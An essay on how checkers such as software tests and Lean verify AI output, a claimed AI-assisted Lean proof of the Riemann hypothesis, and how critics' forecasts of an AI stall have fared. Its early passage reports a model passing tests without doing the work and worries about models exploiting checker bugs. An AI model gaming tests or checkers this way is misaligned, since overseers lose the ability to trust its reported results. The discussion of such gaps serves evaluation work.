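Harder problems need more accurate checkers. If a model is right once in 1,000 tries, a checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones will pass about ten wrong answers for each right one. Even a perfect checker can't help when the model fails every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks.

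Software tests are the most common checkers, and they can accept wrong programs. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass a test on any year from 1901 to 2099, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A model may also find a way to pass without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in some of METR's tasks. A false-accept rate measured on honest mistakes can therefore greatly understate the rate for a model that has learned to look for gaps in the tests.

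### How Lean checks a proof

Lean comes much closer to a perfect checker. It is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean that he had made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code runs to about 17 million lines and contains around 819,000 theorems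 and lemmas.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them, which rules out a proof of some easier statement with the same name.
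4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers all accepted it.

The last check guards against bugs in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people using AI found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen any model do this unless asked to. He wrote a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

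Using several checkers lets fewer wrong answers through. If two checkers each pass one wrong answer in 100 and make unrelated mistakes, only one wrong answer in 10,000 gets past both. Running another checker takes little time once a proof is in Lean. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one of the independent checkers got through the whole proof in under half an hour.

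### When "checked in Lean" means less

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 are less clear-cut. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 (about 9%). OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research mathematics.

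The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that the three papers withdrawn because of a sign error had no Lean code. So mistakes did show up where the checker was missing. Known mistakes were rare, at roughly one in 70 of the results without a complete Lean proof, but a flaw in a long proof can take years to find, and few people can have read many of these papers closely.

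Some papers that do come with Lean code aren't fully checked either. Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean files beside a paper could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

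A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. In a paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one (summarized in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The written argument can have a gap even when the theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, which matters to anyone who learns the method from the text.

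Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, so the answer is certified but nobody can yet explain it from start to finish. Maier reports that even Alpöge hasn't mastered large parts of the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, argued after OpenAI's release that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with such ideas once they understood them. A checker lets people accept an opaque system's answer to one question without trusting the system, but it doesn't make either the system or the answer easier to understand.

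### What did people contribute?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to reports that AI had done it alone. He believes current AI couldn't have, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work throughout.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which credits both him and Claude with a large part of the work. Mathematicians had long ago proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to "many times over". Alpöge had found a simplified setting in which two different ideas worked together, and he steered the project towards the real problem that resembled it. Claude then suggested how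 to imitate the missing counterpart with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, which would have about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

People contributed less to each of OpenAI's results. According to Torres, Quanta Magazine reported that most of them came from a single prompt. People still chose the problems and wrote the mathematics the model was trained on. But hundreds of publishable results from a single prompt are evidence that expert guidance is not essential to all research of this kind.

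### Who gets the credit?

Marcus thinks the industry has built the hybrid systems he called for in 2018 without admitting it. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he argues that most recent progress has come from the harness, which "is really symbolic AI" because it uses loops, conditional rules and Python interpreters. He cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. He interprets GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC games the same way.

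One reply is that this definition of symbolic AI is too broad. Nearly every computer program contains loops and conditional rules, including those that trained the image networks of 2012, and nobody called those networks hybrids. A stronger reply is that trained networks now write the symbols themselves, whereas in the symbolic AI of earlier decades, people worked out the rules and typed them in. A trained network wrote Astra's notes, chose their notation and used them to plan its moves. A model that solves a puzzle with Python also writes the program. On this view, trained networks have learned to use symbols, as people do when they write things down.

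Marcus can answer that people need the pencil. An interpreter applies a rule exactly to any input, which his 1990s network could not do. The large difference that code made on the hidden-rule puzzles shows that models still can't do this dependably over hundreds of steps. The Riemann proof also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which Marcus describes as more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over years.

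Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects steps, so it could not have suggested a chain of √X theta lifts. Over half of OpenAI's October results had no complete Lean proof, so the model could evidently produce research mathematics without finishing one. Whether it used Lean along the way is unknown. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains mainly that OpenAI disclosed neither its procedure nor its model's design.

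Marcus has long argued that larger networks and more data would not be enough on their own, and developers' heavy use of interpreters, search and checkers supports him. The evidence is less clear on his further claim that networks would need symbolic machinery to handle abstractions. Astra's notes count against that claim if ordinary training produced them and for it if OpenAI built in something extra, but outsiders can't tell which. Marcus welcomed the notes but wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is.

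### Where no checker exists

Marcus said the model behind the October results might be a real step towards AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". After the Riemann proof, he leaned towards the second view and compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like Lean or Mathlib.

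Checkers catch models' errors, and developers also use them in training to reward successful attempts. In fields without a checker, models therefore get less practice and more of their errors go uncaught. Models' weak spots in late 2026, such as designing AI tests for METR and doing Epoch AI's everyday work, fit this pattern.

Many tasks are partly checkable. A program can look up whether a court decision exists, which would have caught the invented cases in the 2023 brief. Telling whether a real decision supports the lawyer's argument takes judgment, and people are unreliable at similar work, as the misquotations in medical articles show.

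Developers can use a second model as the judge, but it may accept a large share of wrong answers. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether clauses added to school arithmetic problems were irrelevant, they must have disagreed about at least 24% of the clauses. Judging whether a business plan is sound is far harder.

In the sciences, the checker is usually an experiment. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, contrasts mathematical proof with a neuroscientist's world of "evidence, experiments, and data". Experiments are slow and expensive, and they sometimes give wrong results. If one in 20 of a model's hypotheses is true, and an experiment confirms every true one but also 5% of the false ones, about half of the confirmed hypotheses are false. Repeating the experiments would remove most of the false ones, but it would add time and expense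 that checking a proof with a Lean kernel avoids.

Still, models' abilities extend beyond checkable fields. They translate, summarize and explain for millions of people with no checker in place. Claude Fable 5.2 also answers most hard factual questions correctly without search or tools, although such questions have definite answers and so are easy to grade in training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, sets nearly the same limit as Marcus but thinks far more work falls within it. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalize to "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. It is easy to test whether a change to the training code makes it run faster, but other parts of that work, such as choosing which experiment to run or designing a new test, depend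 on the kind of judgment that METR found lacking.

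## Do the surviving flaws bear out the forecasts of a stall?

Forecasts of a stall have failed so far, and the surviving flaws do little to support them. Progress may still slow on tasks whose results no program can check, but the critics who forecast a stall expected it sooner and across the whole field. Marcus's narrower predictions about what AI would not be able to do by a given date have been more accurate.

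### Forecasts of a winter or a wall

An AI winter is a period when interest in AI and funding for it collapse, as happened after the 1980s boom in rule-based "expert systems". Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, predicted another in *AI winter is well on its way* (May 2018). He gave no date, comparing a winter to a stock market crash, which nobody can time but which is "almost certain" to come at some point (full text republished by VentureBeat, 2018).

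Piekniewski mainly argued that making networks bigger had stopped improving results. Image classifiers had levelled off once they used about 100 times the computing power of the network that set the ImageNet record in 2012. He thought more computing would add little without ten times as much data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much. Nine months later, OpenAI showed with GPT-2 that web text could supply it too. Piekniewski also pointed out that Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, had gone from 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018, which is weak evidence about the technology.

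That October he followed up with *AI winter* (2018), explaining that he had not expected the hype to fade yet because it lags behind what is really happening. He quoted Chollet, who had just called the rate of progress "the slowest in 5 years". He also wrote that, as far as he knew, AI had not solved the video game Montezuma's Revenge, but three days later he added a note that OpenAI had done so.

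Piekniewski was partly right about self-driving cars, his main example. He relayed reports that General Motors would probably miss its 2019 launch and that Uber might sell its self-driving unit, and both happened. He also thought Waymo, the leading company, was far from serious deployment, but in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

Jérôme Pesenti, who led AI at Facebook, gave a more limited warning in July 2019. By OpenAI's count, the computing power behind the most advanced systems had grown tenfold every year since 2012. VentureBeat (2019) reports that Pesenti expected more computing to keep helping but said that nobody could keep up that pace. The arithmetic supports him, since a training run that cost $1 million in 2019 would cost $10 trillion in 2026 if it used ten times as much computing each year and computing got no cheaper.

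Pesenti also said that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford to spend on one experiment, but he was far off. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus cites a report that one recent family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop.

Marcus made his best-known forecast in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. The text is more cautious than the title. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and are "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had gained little on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

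Such cautious wording is hard to score, but if the limits had been that close, they should have shown up within a few years. Instead, GPT-4 came out a year later, and by METR's measurements, the software tasks that agents can complete have since grown in length from a few minutes to many hours.

Others kept forecasting an AI winter. In March 2023, William Eden argued that AI systems were too unreliable and hard to understand, would not improve much, or would not make enough money. In reply, Grunewald (2023) put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5% in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global AI investment. In early 2024, according to IFLScience, Rodney Brooks warned that a winter might be "just around the corner". Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every January (Brooks, 2023), but this warning had no date.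 No winter has occurred by Grunewald's definition.

### Predictions with a deadline

Marcus has also made predictions that others can check:

| Made | Prediction | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AI will fail at least three of five tasks | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | No AI will be smarter than every individual person | End of 2025 | Correct |
| December 2024 | AI will fail at least three of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
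| 2025 | No single system will do more than four of those ten | End of 2025 | Correct |

The first was a reply to Elon Musk, who had said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that in 2029 AI would still not be able to do at least three of these things:

- Watch a movie and say accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
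- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a program can check.

Within days, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In June 2024, Marcus added that one system must do all three tasks, saying that three separate systems would obviously not count as general. This reading of "general" is reasonable, but it also makes the bet harder for him to lose.

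The April 2024 prediction was a response to another forecast from Musk, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, but Musk never accepted. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) notes that Musk has since made much the same forecast for the end of 2027.

Only the December 2024 bet has found a taker. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI systems would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs more than about a 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Under the terms in Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges decides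 the outcome. The terms suggest allowing about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task.

Marcus could easily win this bet even if AI progress doesn't stall. Three of the ten tasks require AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus wins if AI fails at those three, even if it can do the other seven. In January 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave him an 83% chance of winning. Yet Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* also shows a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his five 2029 tasks before 2030. So people who expected rapid progress could also expect Marcus to win.

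On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The next day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which finished nearly all of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. One of the ten tasks is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, but the ARC games are simpler than most commercial ones, so the judges might not count this as a pass. The Navier–Stokes proof, released later that month, is relevant to the task of making major discoveries, although the judges may not have mathematics in mind. Marcus's count of zero now looks too low, but AI is still far from solving eight of the tasks.

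Of the five tasks for 2029, cooking looks the furthest off. Brooks told Marcus in 2026 that no humanoid robot in use was close to 1% as productive as a person. Bug-free code is a strict standard, since few human teams write 10,000 lines without a bug.

### From a flaw to a stall

In May 2024, 26 months after the Nautilus essay, Marcus wrote that what he had said at the time "still holds, 100%". He gave as reasons that reliability was "still a dream" and that hallucinations were still with us. But a flaw can last without stopping progress. Written out in full, the argument from a flaw to a stall looks like this:

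1. Deep learning systems have a certain flaw.
2. More data and better training will not shrink it much.
3. It blocks the abilities that further progress depends on.
4. Nobody will find a way around it.
5. So progress will stall.

The critics gave much more evidence that the flaws exist than for the three assumptions that follow, all of which have to hold. Someone who gives each assumption a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should give only a 34% chance that all three are true.

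Some of the flaws have shrunk. The best models now get far fewer hard factual questions wrong than those of a year earlier. Models have also become better at unfamiliar problems. In 2022 Marcus pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, where a rule-based program had beaten the best deep learning entries by three to one. Less than five years later, Astra mastered the unfamiliar ARC games. The contest did not mark a limit for deep learning, though the two results aren't directly comparable because NetHack games are much longer.

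In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus was too quick to assume that more training would not help. He discussed a network with 2 billion weights that still got many multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic examples, and concluded that such models don't truly understand multiplication "no matter how much data you train them on". One small network can't show what larger ones or better training methods would achieve.

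Data hunger and vulnerability to attack have been more stubborn.

Data hunger mostly hasn't kept AI from gaining the abilities that matter, because developers could collect, buy or generate the data they needed. KataGo became superhuman in ordinary play despite its weakness. Driving is a better example for the skeptics. In his letter to Musk, Marcus argued that rare situations, where there is little data to learn from, might be enough on their own to prevent AGI by 2029, and he cited a Tesla that had driven itself into a $3 million jet. Rare situations did delay self-driving cars by years, but they did not stop Waymo from carrying passengers without a driver.

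Code interpreters, search and checkers already help models avoid many arithmetic and factual errors. But nobody has found a comparable fix for poor judgment in work such as designing a useful test of AI. Poor judgment is the strongest argument for a slowdown, though that argument still needs evidence that better training won't help.

### How much is a surviving flaw worth as evidence?

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is:

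odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the forecast is right / chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Suppose that in 2022 someone saw a 50% chance that deep learning would hit a wall within a year or two. The percentages in this example are invented. If the wall was near, the chance that the flaws would still be around in 2026 might be 95%. Without a wall, it might be 90%, because engineers rarely remove every trace of a flaw even in a fast-moving field. The ratio of these chances is 95/90, or about 1.06, so learning that the flaws persist should barely change that person's estimate.

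Rapid progress is a different kind of evidence. It might have a 60% chance of happening if no stall was near, but only a 5% chance if one was, so observing it cuts the odds of a nearby stall to a twelfth of what they were.

| What the person has learned | Chance if a wall was near | Chance if not | Probability that a wall was near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 50% |
| The flaws persist | 95% | 90% | 51% |
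| Progress was also rapid | 5% | 60% | 8% |

The result depends on what "persist" means. If it means only that a model still sometimes makes things up, it is almost no evidence of a wall, because this would be expected with or without one. If it means that the error rate has not fallen, it is much stronger evidence, because the rate should usually fall if there is no wall. If there were a 30% chance of the rate not falling without a wall, persistence would raise the probability of a wall from 50% to 76%, and rapid progress would then lower it to 21%. But error rates for several of the flaws have fallen a great deal.

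The calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent once you know whether there is a wall, which is only roughly true. It also covers only a wall that was near in 2022. Someone who expects one in 2030 would have predicted the same progress up to 2026 as someone who expects none. The record so far therefore can't rule out a later stall, or a winter that Piekniewski said would come "at some point". Years without a winter don't refute a forecast that has no date, but they don't support it either.

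### Did the critics forecast only the limits of scaling?

The skeptics' best defence is that they predicted the limits of pure scaling, which means making networks larger and training them on more data without changing the method. Developers then changed the method by rewarding models for solving problems step by step and by adding search, code interpreters and checkers. On this view, the limits of pure scaling were real, and developers got past them with these changes.

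Marcus said much of this beforehand, starting in his 2018 paper. In the Nautilus essay, he wrote that larger models might get better at predicting words without gaining real comprehension, and he recommended hybrids of deep learning and symbolic systems. In his letter to Musk two months later, he said the field would have to invest in other ideas to reach AGI within the decade.

He was arguing against a view that people really held. The Nautilus essay names OpenAI as the most direct advocate of simply gathering more data. The slow progress of larger models on the first ARC puzzles is evidence against that view.

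The defence is weaker when applied to everything Marcus forecast. He told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay "was about why scaling wouldn’t get us to AGI". The essay does argue that, but it also says scaling might already be reaching its limits. Scaling could fall short of AGI and still bring many years of large gains, but a nearby limit would end those gains soon.

The warning about diminishing returns was also old by then. Chollet had given it in 2017, and Marcus had repeated it in 2018. Anyone who acted on it in 2018 or 2022 would have missed GPT-3 or GPT-4, respectively.

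Defenders of deep learning can also reply that reasoning models are still neural networks. Marcus counts the tools and harnesses these models use as symbolic AI, and his 2022 essay called AlphaGo a hybrid because it combined a network with a search through possible moves. But if AlphaGo was a hybrid, leading laboratories were building hybrids by 2016, and a limit on pure scaling was no reason to expect the whole field to stall.

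This defence helps Piekniewski less, because he saw a decline in deep learning "and probably in AI in general". He did write that "a different paradigm is needed", and suggested training systems to predict everything they would perceive next. He had images and robots in mind, but language models also learn by predicting what comes next, so he was more accurate about the method than about the AI winter.

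### The optimists' forecasts

Many of the optimists' forecasts have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI had not replaced any radiologists when Marcus wrote his Nautilus essay in 2022.

Optimists also underestimated how long hallucinations would last. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. But when the AA-Omniscience benchmark came out in November 2025, most models tested still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

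Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* checked a sample of forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, a prediction Taylor judged false in the sense that matters. Another forecaster had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Taylor warns that the sample is biased, since people who make bold near-term predictions tend to expect AI to impress.

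Some of these forecasts were right about the direction but too early. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled a Millennium Prize problem about nine months after that deadline. According to the Nautilus essay, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also claimed that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. Marcus replied, "Maybe, but maybe not." Chatbots now do both, though not always reliably.

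Skeptics have also had to abandon predictions about timing. After the mathematician Daniel Litt mocked exaggerated claims about AI in March 2025, Tamay Besiroglu bet him that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the Annals of Mathematics, a top journal, for at most $100,000 each. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026, less than a year and a half into the five years. In 2023 Taylor doubted that models would soon manage a word puzzle about repeated words, but she later marked that prediction wrong and wrote that she had underestimated them.

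### A crash instead of a stall

Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. He expected price wars because companies using similar methods and data would struggle to keep a lead. He also thought customers would earn too little from unreliable models. In November 2026, Marcus acknowledged that "there is an argument that things are improving", but doubted they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. Three days later, after sharp falls in technology shares, he declared in *Game over, man?* (2026) that the AI bubble had popped.

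This forecast differs from the one in 2022, because share prices can fall while the technology improves. Four days after Marcus declared the bubble over, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A crash in investment could still cause a stall. If unreliable models earn too little, investors may stop paying for larger ones, and progress would then slow for lack of money even though the flaw never blocked it technically. Such a stall need not be permanent. Neural networks lost favor for more than a decade after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of the simplest ones in 1969, then returned in the 1980s and again in 2012.
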